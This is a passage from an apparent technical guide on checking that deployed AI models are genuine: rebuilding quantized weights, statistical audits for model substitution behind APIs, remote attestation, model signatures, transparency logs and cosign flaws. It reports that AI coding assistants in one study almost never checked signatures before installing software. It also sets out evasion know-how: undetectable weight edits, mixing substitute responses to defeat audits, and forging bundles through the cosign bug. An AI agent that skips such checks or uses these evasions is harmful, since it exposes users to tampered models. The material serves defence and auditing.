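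This is a single preprint, and its trial covered only small models, one publisher and one quantizing program. It still shows that the retailer should ask the support agent's supplier for the hash of the source weights, the quantizer's release and build settings, the format of each tensor, and the calibration file with its hash. According to Liu and Tsai, none of the signing and attestation specifications they examined, including CycloneDX's format for machine-learning models, requires the calibration file or a build record detailed enough to repeat the build. The retailer will probably have to require these items in the contract. If the supplier cannot provide them, the three files will still pass their hash checks, but the retailer will not be able to verify that the model was derived from the developer's weights.

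A successful rebuild also does not show that the source model is safe. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which someone prepares a full-precision model that misbehaves only after quantization. Converting such a model without tampering still reproduces the attack.

### Telling tampering from rounding

If the tester's rebuild is close but not an exact match, the natural next step is to ask whether the differences look like rounding or tampering.

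In a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, the compiler setting alone changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step typically moves it by about 0.27 standard deviations, so Liu and Tsai counted only the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Between untampered builds, this share ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on the environments compared. A tester who does not know the supplier's environment therefore has to tolerate differences of up to 0.19%. In Liu and Tsai's tests, a tester using that limit could detect scattered tampering once it reached about 0.2% of the weights. An intruder could therefore alter about two million weights in that model without being detected.

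An intruder who chooses the weights carefully needs to change fewer of them. In the paper's own test, an attack raised the score of one chosen word by making tiny changes to the row of weights that represents it, each too small for the paper's statistics to detect. After the prompt "the opposite of hot is", the altered model answered "hot". The attack changed the model's answer on two of the three prompts tested. Statistical comparison can help explain a small mismatch, but a tester should not pass a file on that basis. If an exact rebuild is impossible, the supplier could instead quantize the model on hardware that signs a report of which program ran on which inputs.

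### Checking a random sample of blocks

A tester may want to save time by rebuilding only some of the blocks. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of them, a randomly chosen block is untouched with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent choices are all untouched with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching the tampering is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

For *f* = 0.1% and a 95% chance, *k* has to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or 2,995 blocks.

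The fraction refers to blocks, not weights. The 4-bit format in the trial groups weights into superblocks of 256. If an intruder alters 0.1% of the weights at random, about 23% of the superblocks will contain at least one altered weight, and 12 samples are enough. If the intruder instead alters one word's row, the changes affect only a handful of the roughly six million superblocks, and 2,995 samples will almost certainly miss them. Liu and Tsai calculate that finding 100 altered superblocks in a model with 7 billion weights would take up to about 810,000 samples.

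Sampling also assumes that an honest rebuild always produces the same file. Otherwise, a block could differ even if the original conversion was honest. Sampling saves little work if the developer published a single hash for all the source weights, because the tester has to download all of them, about 14 GB for that model, to confirm that the sampled parts are genuine, and may as well then rebuild the whole file.

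### When the model is behind an API

A customer who reaches a model through an API sees only its responses. Three kinds of evidence can partly replace the missing hash.

| Evidence | What the provider has to do | What the tester needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | Sign a claim about the model | The provider's public key | Who is responsible for the claim |
| Output comparison | Answer requests as usual | A copy of the claimed model, or older responses | Whether the responses differ from the expected ones |
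| Remote attestation | Use suitable hardware and let the tester check the server's code | Expected hashes for the server and the weights | Which software and weights a machine loaded |

A signed statement costs almost nothing and gives the customer something to rely on in a dispute, but the provider can sign it and still send requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers of model access and reported one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, although its responses matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. Fingerprinting infers a model from the style of its output, so the match is strong grounds for suspicion but not proof.

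Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family or developer, but gave their size or level of quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when the model had a hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama.

### Comparing responses with a reference copy

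If the claimed model has open weights, the tester can run a copy and statistically compare many of its responses with the provider's. Checking for identical text does not work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, with two models set to always choose the most likely next token (the unit of text a model produces, often part of a word). No service's output exactly matched their local copy's, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A statistical test has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest provider, and a power, which is how often it detects a real substitution.

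Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out the standard form of this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect several responses to each prompt from both the API and the reference copy, then count the positions at which pairs of responses have the same token. If the API runs the reference model, its responses should match the copy's responses about as often as the copy's responses match each other. With 25 prompts, ten responses to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

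They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The tests had a 1% false-alarm rate and cost less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. All the endpoints run by Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study, passed. Liang had co-founded the company and disclosed this in the paper.

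A provider whose endpoint is flagged is not necessarily cheating. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test flagged one Mistral endpoint every time because the service dropped a leading space. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

Their own test sends each of 100 everyday prompts to the API only once, so that a provider cannot recognise the audit by its repeated prompts. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times, and the tester ranks the API's response among those 100 by how well the copy predicts its words. For an honest provider, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test's chance of detecting 4-bit versions of three small models, averaged over every possible share of substituted responses, was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit versions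 it was only 0.05 to 0.13, close to the 5% false-alarm rate.

A provider's best way to hide a substituted model is to mix its responses with the genuine model's. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from an 8-bit version of the model. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives each possible next token, reveal much smaller changes, but many APIs return few or none of them.

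### A test for partial substitution

The most recent of these methods is designed for mixing. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send 200 requests and use a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each response is. At each token, they take the surprisal *s* (minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to that token) and subtract *H*, the surprisal the copy would expect on average. They add up these differences over the response and divide by the standard deviation of the sum:

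*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √(Σσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. A response that the claimed model wrote should have a *z* near zero.

Honest providers complicate this because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. These settings shift the scores of all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual outliers. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the responses with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. That threshold, between 5 and 8 in the main tests, was set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. If a provider substitutes 10% of 200 responses, about 20 come from the other model, and the test detects the substitution only if enough of those 20 have *z* above 3.

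The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the authors classed as honest. To measure power, they mixed real responses from substitute models with local responses from the claimed model. The table gives the power when a provider claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but takes 10% of its responses from a substitute model.

| Substitute | Short responses, 200 requests | Short responses, 400 requests | Long responses, 200 requests | Long responses, 400 requests |
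|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The test is good at detecting a different model but unreliable for a close relative, and it missed one relative completely on long responses. On short responses, it also passed every endpoint that openly served 4-bit weights. On long responses, it flagged some of these endpoints for Gemma, the other claimed model, but almost never those for Qwen. A provider who secretly quantizes the claimed model would therefore often pass. The test's developers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, evaluated it themselves. They report that the tests by Gao and by Zhu detected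 nothing at the 10% rate, but they used adapted versions that had to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings.

The number of requests needed to detect substitution rises quickly as the substituted share falls. The formula for sampling blocks gives a lower limit. With 1% substitution, a tester needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of receiving even one substituted response, and must then still recognise it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) derives that a tenfold smaller share takes ten times as many requests if the substitute's responses are easy to tell apart from the original model's, and a hundred times as many if they are hard to tell apart.

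Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. At a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve monthly audits of an honest provider have a 46% chance of producing at least one, so testers should follow a flag with a larger second test before accusing the provider. A report of a pass should include the number of requests and the smallest substitution the test could reliably detect. If the provider cooperates, both sides can use the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this makes generation almost repeatable, so a substitute is much easier to detect.

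None of these tests applies directly to the support agent's embedding model, because it returns lists of numbers instead of text. Its outputs should be easier to compare, since an embedding model normally doesn't choose words at random. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run a copy on a few hundred ordinary customer messages and compare its lists with the provider's, allowing for small rounding differences. Otherwise, the tester can save today's lists and compare them with next month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes in text models. The tester can then detect that the provider changed something, but not which model it was running originally.

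### Remote attestation of the server

Remote attestation gives the tester evidence about the machine rather than the model's responses. The provider runs the model inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys the host never holds. At launch, the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key the tester can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this extends to GPUs: the main processor and the GPU each produce a report, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the reports pass verification.

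The measurement at launch covers the server program but not necessarily the weights, which the program may load later. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to check the weights too. The server's code is open source, so the tester can confirm that it hashes whatever weights it loads. The server adds that hash to the signed evidence, and the tester can rely on it because the measurement shows that this code is running. If the AIBOM declares a hash that the supplier computed in the same way, the tester can compare the two, and the provider can keep the weights secret.

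The tester should send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the attestation report, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report. The encrypted connection must also end inside the attested machine; otherwise the provider could show the tester one server and answer customers from another. The provider must supply evidence for each server that handles the retailer's requests.

This protection probably slows a server too little to be the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the bigger barrier, since providers need the right hardware, open server code and published hashes.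 Some services already exist. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

With attestation, the customer trusts the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider, and a flaw in the hardware would undermine every attestation report that depends on it. But of the three kinds of evidence, only attestation could allow the embedding model's entry on the support agent's list to be marked as a match or mismatch. If the provider doesn't offer it, the entry stays unverifiable, even if the model's output passes every comparison.

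## Validating signatures and attestations

A provider that offers no remote attestation can still sign a claim about the embedding model, and the support agent's supplier can sign claims about everything else on its list. The retailer may therefore receive several signatures with one delivery, each covering different things. A tester who checks only one can easily assume it covers more than it does.

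### Three signatures on one delivery

A signature on the AIBOM covers the list as a document. The tester verifies the signature against the AIBOM file and expects the signer to be the list's author.

A signature on the model covers the bytes of its files. The tester expects whoever produced the files to have signed them, so the 16-bit weights should carry the original developer's signature, and the 4-bit files and the adapter should carry the supplier's.

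An attestation about how a model was made is a signed statement, for example that a certain training job produced the adapter from a certain dataset. The tester has to check that the supplier or its build system signed it, and that the hash in the statement matches that of the deployed adapter.

A signed AIBOM with correct hashes ties the files only to the AIBOM's author, who may be an outside consultancy. It doesn't show that the supplier released them. The formats also differ. Cosign handles bills of materials and in-toto attestations under separate specifications, according to Sigstore, and models have their own signature format.

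### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a format that keeps the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model. The signature file has four layers, each inside the next:

- **File hashes.** The signing tool hashes every file of the model, or every portion of a very large file.
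- **In-toto statement.** The tool puts the manifest, which pairs each path with its hash, into a statement in the in-toto format.
- **Signing envelope.** The envelope holds the encoded statement, a label for the type of content, and the signature.
- **Signature bundle.** The outer layer adds what a verifier needs to check the signature. This is a public key, a chain of certificates or, for Sigstore signatures, a certificate and the evidence of a log entry.

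An in-toto statement has a subject (the artifacts it is about) and a predicate (what it asserts about them). Descriptions differ on which of these holds the manifest, the list of paths and hashes. The README of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library that implements the format, places it in the subject. In a personal tutorial, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the verifier reads it from the predicate and then checks one further hash for the whole model. A tester who writes a parser instead of using the library should first open a real bundle to see where the manifest is.

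The signature covers only the files that the signer put in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that works when publishers sign only some artifacts, such as the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open model registries.

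Signers can use an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which uses a key only briefly. In the keyless method, the signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to the key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. A thief has no long-lived key to steal, but could still sign models after taking over the signer's account.

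### The order of verification

The tester, or the tool, goes through five steps:

1. Check the envelope's signature with the public key from the bundle or certificate.
2. Check that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and was valid at the time of signing.
3. Compare the signer's identity and identity provider with the expected ones.
4. Recompute the hashes of the deployed files.
5. Compare the computed hashes with the signed manifest, in both directions.

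A short-lived certificate will have expired long before the test, so the second step requires knowing when the signer used it. The log evidence in the bundle supplies that time.

Verification needs both the signature check and the identity check. Certificates are public, so anyone can copy IBM's certificate into a bundle, but they can't produce a signature that passes the first step without the matching secret key. Anyone with a GitHub account can make a signature that passes the first two steps. CoSAI advises users to check the signer's identity against their organisation's policy before they check the model's integrity. This order also saves time because hashing is the slow part.

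The tester should get the expected identity from the contract or directly from the supplier. A script that reads it from the bundle compares the identity with itself, so the identity check always passes. The tester should also check the identity provider, because an account name at one login service may belong to somebody else at another.

Identities are harder to match when an automated workflow does the signing, because the certificate names the code repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alert whenever a software package's full signing identity changes. The rule raised alerts for 75.8% of the packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, largely because the certificates name the branch or tag. The retailer and supplier should agree in advance which repository and workflow may sign,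 and which branches or tags are acceptable.

### IBM's command for Granite models

IBM publishes a complete verification command for its Granite models. It runs the library's `verify sigstore` command, which checks keyless signatures, with these options:

| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| `--signature model.sig` | Names the file that contains the signature bundle |
| `--ignore-paths .git` | Leaves Git's internal folder out of the check |
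| `--ignore-paths .gitattributes` | Leaves out a file of Git settings |
| `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | States who must have signed |
| `--identity_provider`, with the address of IBM's login service | States which service must have confirmed that identity |
| `.` | Tells the tool that the model is in the current folder |

IBM calls model signing experimental, and its instructions contain some inconsistencies. The text names version 1.0.1 of the library, but the installation command fetches 1.1.1. The signer's address is in lower case in the text but has capitals in the command, and a case-sensitive comparison would accept only one of them. Removing the two `--ignore-paths` options may not make the check stricter, because Sigstore's library ignores Git-related paths by default.

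NVIDIA signs its models with a conventional certificate instead. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user identifies the model version in a container, downloads that version again with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and verifies the download. This shows that the published copy is genuine. To check the copy in the container, the tester still has to run the verification on the container's own files or compare their hashes with those of the verified copy.

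The model, the signature and the certificate all come from NVIDIA's own service, so an intruder who controlled it could replace all three together. Comparing the certificate with a copy saved earlier would reveal such a swap. The verifier is also downloaded, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the hash of its package before installing it.

### Tests that the verifier must fail

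Successful verification is reassuring only if the same setup rejects bad input. The tester can check this by making each of the following changes to a separate copy of the model and verifying each copy.

| Change to the copy | Error if verification still succeeds |
|---|---|
| Sign the model with the tester's own account | The verifier accepts any signer |
| Replace the signature with a genuine one for a different model | The verifier does not compare the statement with the deployed files |
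| Put back an older version with its original signature | Nobody specified which version to expect |
| Add an unsigned file beside the signed ones | The verifier checks only the files in the manifest |
| Add a file under an ignored path | The exceptions leave room for unsigned files |
| Delete the signature | The setup treats an absent signature as a pass |

The tester should first confirm that an unchanged copy passes, because a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on these six tests. The tester should also check the reason for each rejection, since a mistyped path also produces an error. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), deleting a model's configuration file made verification fail with the message "Signature mismatch". The signature was intact, but the set of files no longer matched the one that had been signed.

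Ordinary verification will not detect the older version, because its files match its signature and the signer is the right one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an intruder who controls the storage can also substitute any other model signed by the same identity. Kliukovkin proposes that operators specify the expected hash, or the model's name and, where available, its version, but leaves open how to make sure a signed version is recent. The retailer can detect the swap by checking the files against the hashes in the current AIBOM, unless the intruder has also put back the old AIBOM, whose signature is still valid. The tester should therefore ask the supplier which AIBOM release is current.

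IBM's command will probably miss the file under the ignored path, because the option makes it skip that path. The simplest remedy is to deploy the model from a copy without the Git folder, so nothing needs to be skipped.

An intruder who can replace a file in storage can also delete its signature. Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models, therefore blocks a model from starting if the signature is missing or if the verifier crashes or cannot reach the authorities it trusts. The design also has a warning-only mode, which Kliukovkin describes as a temporary migration aid that provides no protection. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper came out in July 2026.

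Established tools also have checks that pass without examining anything. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a 2022 vulnerability in cosign. When a user asked for an attestation of a particular type, cosign could report success even if none of that type existed, as long as some other attestation had a valid signature.

Hill also examined a verifier of his own for files of test evidence. Its code could reject a file in 112 places, and he disabled these one at a time to see whether his tests would detect the change. They missed 75. The 16 tampered files he had made to prove the verifier could reject bad input exercised only 10 of the 112 places. This is one person's measurement of one program, but it suggests that six tests cover little of a verifier. They show that it makes six important checks, but a fault elsewhere could still let a forgery through.

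### Who made a claim and whether it is true

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Each is an assertion "as attested by identity A". Verifying the signature confirms that A made the assertion but doesn't show whether it is true.

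The retailer can test the integrity claim by hashing the file, and could test a benchmark score by running the benchmark. It cannot test the supplier's account of the adapter's training data, and the signature would be valid even if that account were false.

The time of signing matters even when the signer is honest. CoSAI notes that a claim made at the end of training differs from the same claim made at publication, because an insider could have changed the model in between. The publisher would then unknowingly sign the altered files. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, which lets a tester compare the hashes from the two dates.

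Defenders of signing can argue that signatures are useful because they make lying riskier, even if they don't guarantee that a claim is true. CoSAI bases its guidance on this idea, with users deciding which identities to trust and reducing that trust if a claim turns out to be false. A signed statement also helps in a dispute. If the contract requires the supplier to attest to its training data, the supplier cannot easily deny its claims later or blame a reseller for changing the text.

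This is a good argument when the supplier is an established company with a contract and other customers to lose. It is weaker for an anonymous uploader, who can open a new account after being caught. It also depends on someone discovering the lie, which for training data may take a leaked document, a whistleblower or a court order. The threat of punishment is therefore weakest for the claims that the retailer cannot check. A supplier could also blame a stolen key or account, and the retailer would need other evidence to show who had used it.

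### Linking claims into chains

False claims are harder to sustain when each statement refers to the hashes in earlier ones. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and makes it the second of three maturity levels. The first is signing single models, and the third is keeping detailed records that software can automatically check against policy. A company that retrains somebody else's model is both a user and a producer, so it verifies the statements it received and includes the verified information in its own.

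*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) works this out in more detail. Its Trusted AI Bill of Materials has separate signed records for datasets, training code, weights, configuration and the code that runs the model. For the support agent's adapter, the chain would work roughly as follows. The supplier signs a record with the hash of the support conversations and another with the hash of the training code. The record of the training run refers to both, and the record of the adapter refers to that run. The record of the deployed system refers to the adapter, the configuration and the serving code. If somebody swaps the adapter after training, the replacement's hash won't match the original adapter's record.

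A tester can follow the references backwards and find any record that is missing, altered or inconsistent with those linked to it. A supplier that wants to misstate the training data must keep the false account consistent across several records, and if different companies signed them, it needs their cooperation or their keys. But if one supplier signs every record, as it might for the adapter, it can make up a consistent set.

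Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their scheme does not mean secure, and that the scheme assumes honest dataset providers and sound signing systems. They leave revocation to future work. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, someone must withdraw its record and find every model that depends on it, because the old signatures will still be mathematically valid. For datasets too large to sign in full, they suggest signing hashes of a sample of blocks, which would leave changes to the other blocks undetected.

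They evaluate their scheme by comparing its features with those of model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX for four uses, such as detecting tampering, and rate it highest in each. The evaluation involved no attacks and no outside testers. They also seem to underrate SPDX. They say it cannot express a dataset's role in training, but SPDX 3.0 has the "trainedOn" relationship for this purpose.

In an Internet-Draft, Sharif proposes a longer chain that runs from the training data through quantization and deployment to signatures on the model's individual outputs. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the proposal is not yet a standard.

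### How many models are signed and how many users check

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that it was the first major model registry to do so. IBM signs Granite models on an experimental basis. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, reported that Google was working on a prototype.

There appear to be no published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many models in public registries are signed, or how often people verify the signatures. For earlier years, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2023 study that found that only 0.1% of packages on npm and 0.5% on PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, published signed releases on GitHub. Another 2023 study found a similarly low rate for models on Hugging Face.

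Signing ordinary software has since become more common, at least among active projects. In samples that Santos-Grueiro collected in 2026, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had a keyless signature on at least one release. The samples favour packages that release often, so the shares for all packages are probably lower. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, the share signed with conventional keys was 99%. The gap suggests that a registry's rules affect signing more than publishers' enthusiasm does.

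There is even less evidence on verification. Kliukovkin writes that signature checks on downloaded models are still manual on the serving side. The time needed for hashing doesn't justify leaving them manual, because files can be hashed as they download. In Kliukovkin's test with a 140 GB file, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added 53%. The test did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself.

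AI coding assistants now install much of the software that people used to install themselves, and they rarely check it. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install six research programs. Some copies had valid signatures, attestations or SBOMs, while others had signatures or attestations from the wrong issuer. The assistants, running on three models, opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine of 1,920 trials, and never ran a verification command. Three more capable models did not run one either in 216 further trials. Requiring approval for each command did not change this.

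The study covered software packages rather than model files, and nobody had told the assistants to verify anything. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) separately examined 9,659 changes that coding agents had made to files for automated releases and testing. Only 23 mentioned a signature verifier, and of those, seven added a check and none removed one.

Shan concludes that the program running the assistant must do the verification, because neither the model nor the approval step did. The same reasoning applies to the retailer's server, where a start-up script can refuse unsigned or wrongly signed models without anyone having to remember to check.

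## Validating transparency-log entries

A start-up script that refuses unsigned models will still load a malicious one if a thief has signed it with the supplier's key. A transparency log cannot prevent this, but if verifiers require a log entry, the thief has to record the signature in a public log, where the supplier can recognise an entry it did not make.

This works only if the retailer's verifier requires a log entry and someone at the supplier reads the log. If the verifier doesn't require an entry, the thief can leave it out. If nobody at the supplier reads the log, customers keep installing the file even though the evidence is public. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), an account by the security company Trail of Bits of its work on Sigstore's monitoring tool, warns that an entry does not make a file trustworthy and that a log loses much of its value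 if nobody monitors it.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

A transparency log of a supplier's signatures makes changed or deleted entries detectable, whereas the operator of an ordinary database could change or delete a row unnoticed. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for model weights. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define the tree for logs of website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

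Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes. The log hashes each entry *e* with a zero byte in front, and then hashes the results in pairs with a one byte in front:

*h*₁ = H(0x00 ‖ *e*₁)

*h*₁₂ = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

The two prefixes differ so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Pairing continues until a single hash, the root, remains.

Suppose the log has eight entries, and the sixth records the supplier's signature on the adapter. The tester has that entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of three sibling hashes: *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. The tester computes *h*₆ from the entry and works upwards:

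*h*₅₆ = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₅ ‖ *h*₆)

*h*₅₆₇₈ = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈)

root = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the log's published root, the entry is in the log. The tester does not need to see the other seven entries. A forger could fake the result only by finding different inputs that give the same hash.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Thirty levels hold 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, entries, so a log of about a billion entries needs about 30 hashes per proof. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 960 bytes.

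### Checkpoints, consistency proofs and witnesses

An inclusion proof is only as trustworthy as the root hash it is checked against. The log therefore publishes checkpoints, short signed notes that give its name, number of entries and current root hash.

A consistency proof shows that the log only grew between two checkpoints. Suppose the tester saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The proof consists of *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. Combining the first two must give the old root:

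old root = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆)

Combining all three must give the new one:

new root = H(0x01 ‖ *h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(0x01 ‖ *h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈))

If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had altered or removed one of them, no set of hashes would produce both roots. These proofs are also small, with at most 31 hashes for 2³⁰ entries.

Neither proof detects an operator who keeps two trees. The retailer could receive checkpoints from a tree that contains the thief's entry, while the supplier's monitor receives them from a tree that does not. Each tree is internally consistent, so every proof succeeds for both the retailer and the monitor. Security engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could do this undetected, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem.

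Independent witnesses are such a mechanism, as described in pkg.go.dev's *Witness* (2025), the documentation of an open-source witness program. A witness stores the last checkpoint it accepted from each log. When a new one arrives, the witness checks a consistency proof between the two and adds its own signature only if the proof holds. After signing a checkpoint from one tree, it rejects any checkpoint from a tree that has diverged. It may have to accept its first checkpoint without this proof.

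The retailer's verifier and the supplier's monitor also need witnesses in common. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another transparency-log project, pointed out that a log could otherwise show each group of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. If no witnesses are available, the retailer and the supplier can exchange the checkpoints they have received and ask for a consistency proof between them.

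### The order of checks

The signature bundle normally contains the log entry, its inclusion proof and a checkpoint. The tester uses them as follows:

1. Verify the log's signature on the checkpoint, using a key that did not come with the delivery.
2. Verify the inclusion proof against the root in that checkpoint.
3. Compare the entry's contents with this artifact's hash, this signature and this signer's key.
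4. Check that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing.
5. Search the log for other entries by the same identity, and have the supplier explain each one.

In the third comparison, the tester uses the manifest to link a model's log entry to the adapter. The supplier signs a statement that lists the model's files, so the entry contains a hash of the signed statement rather than of the adapter itself. Searching the log for the adapter's own hash may therefore find nothing, even if the supplier logged the signature correctly.

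The tester has to check the time after that comparison, because the time in another signature's entry doesn't show when this one was made. The time must also come from the log or a timestamp service, not from the supplier. A trusted time would help with the support agent's mismatched adapter, which may be the version retrained in July. A July timestamp would show that the supplier had already signed that adapter by then, rather than only after the tester asked about it. Skipping the log check can also weaken the time check. The Go package site, pkg.go.dev, lists a 2026 flaw in which cosign accepted signatures with expired intermediate certificates if users had skipped log verification.

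For the last step, suppose the search finds three entries by the supplier's build workflow. Two match the June and July adapters, and the third dates from a Sunday night in August. The third entry identifies the workflow and includes its signature, but it contains only a hash of the signed file, so the tester cannot tell what the file was. The supplier may find that it was a test build. If nobody can account for it, the supplier should assume that someone else can sign in its name, and the retailer should stop accepting new signatures from that identity until the supplier has regained control of it. The tester should also check that every release the supplier says it logged has an entry.

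### CVE-2026-22703: a genuine entry about something else

In January 2026, the cosign project disclosed that its tool could skip the third step. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-WHQX-F9J3-CH6M* (2026), some versions checked that the log had signed the entry but not that the entry concerned the artifact being verified. A bundle could therefore pass with any genuine entry from Rekor, Sigstore's log, even if that entry contained a different artifact hash, signature and public key.

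Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's signing account and signs a false AIBOM whose hashes match a tampered adapter. Normally, the attacker would have to log that signature, but the flaw lets them copy a log entry from an unrelated software package into the bundle instead. The retailer's copy of cosign finds a valid signature by the expected signer and a genuine log entry, and reports success. When the supplier searches Rekor for its own identity, the false AIBOM does not appear.

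An attacker needed the victim's key or identity to exploit the flaw, which then kept the victim from noticing the misuse in Rekor. In the keyless method, the misuse might still be detectable because Sigstore's certificate authority keeps a separate log of the certificates it issues. A supplier who watches that log could notice a certificate it never requested.

Whether a user was affected depended on the version and settings:

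| Version of cosign | Affected? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not needed |
| 2, up to 2.6.1 | Yes, with default settings | 2.6.2 |
| 3, up to 3.0.3 | Only with non-default settings | 3.0.4 |

In both affected series, the flaw arose when cosign took the log's key from a trusted-root file, which lists the keys a verifier should accept. This happened whether the user supplied the file or cosign fetched it automatically. Users who gave cosign the log's public key through an environment variable instead avoided the problem. Version 3 was safe if the user kept its defaults for both signing and verifying.

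MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity as medium, at 5.5 out of 10. The score reflects a high impact on integrity, but an attacker needs local access and some existing privileges. CISA's assessment, added two days after publication, listed no known exploitation.

Earlier versions of Cosign had the same flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-8GW7-4J42-W388* (2022) describes a bundle check that was meant to verify the artifact's signature, verify the log's signature on the entry, and confirm that the entry refers to that artifact. Cosign did not perform the third check. Version 1.12.0 fixed this, but a later code reorganisation reintroduced the flaw. Corgea's *Improper Certificate Validation in Cosign* reproduces an advisory for another early case, in which anyone who could replace a container image's stored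 signature could attach an unrelated entry to it.

### A regression test for the verifier

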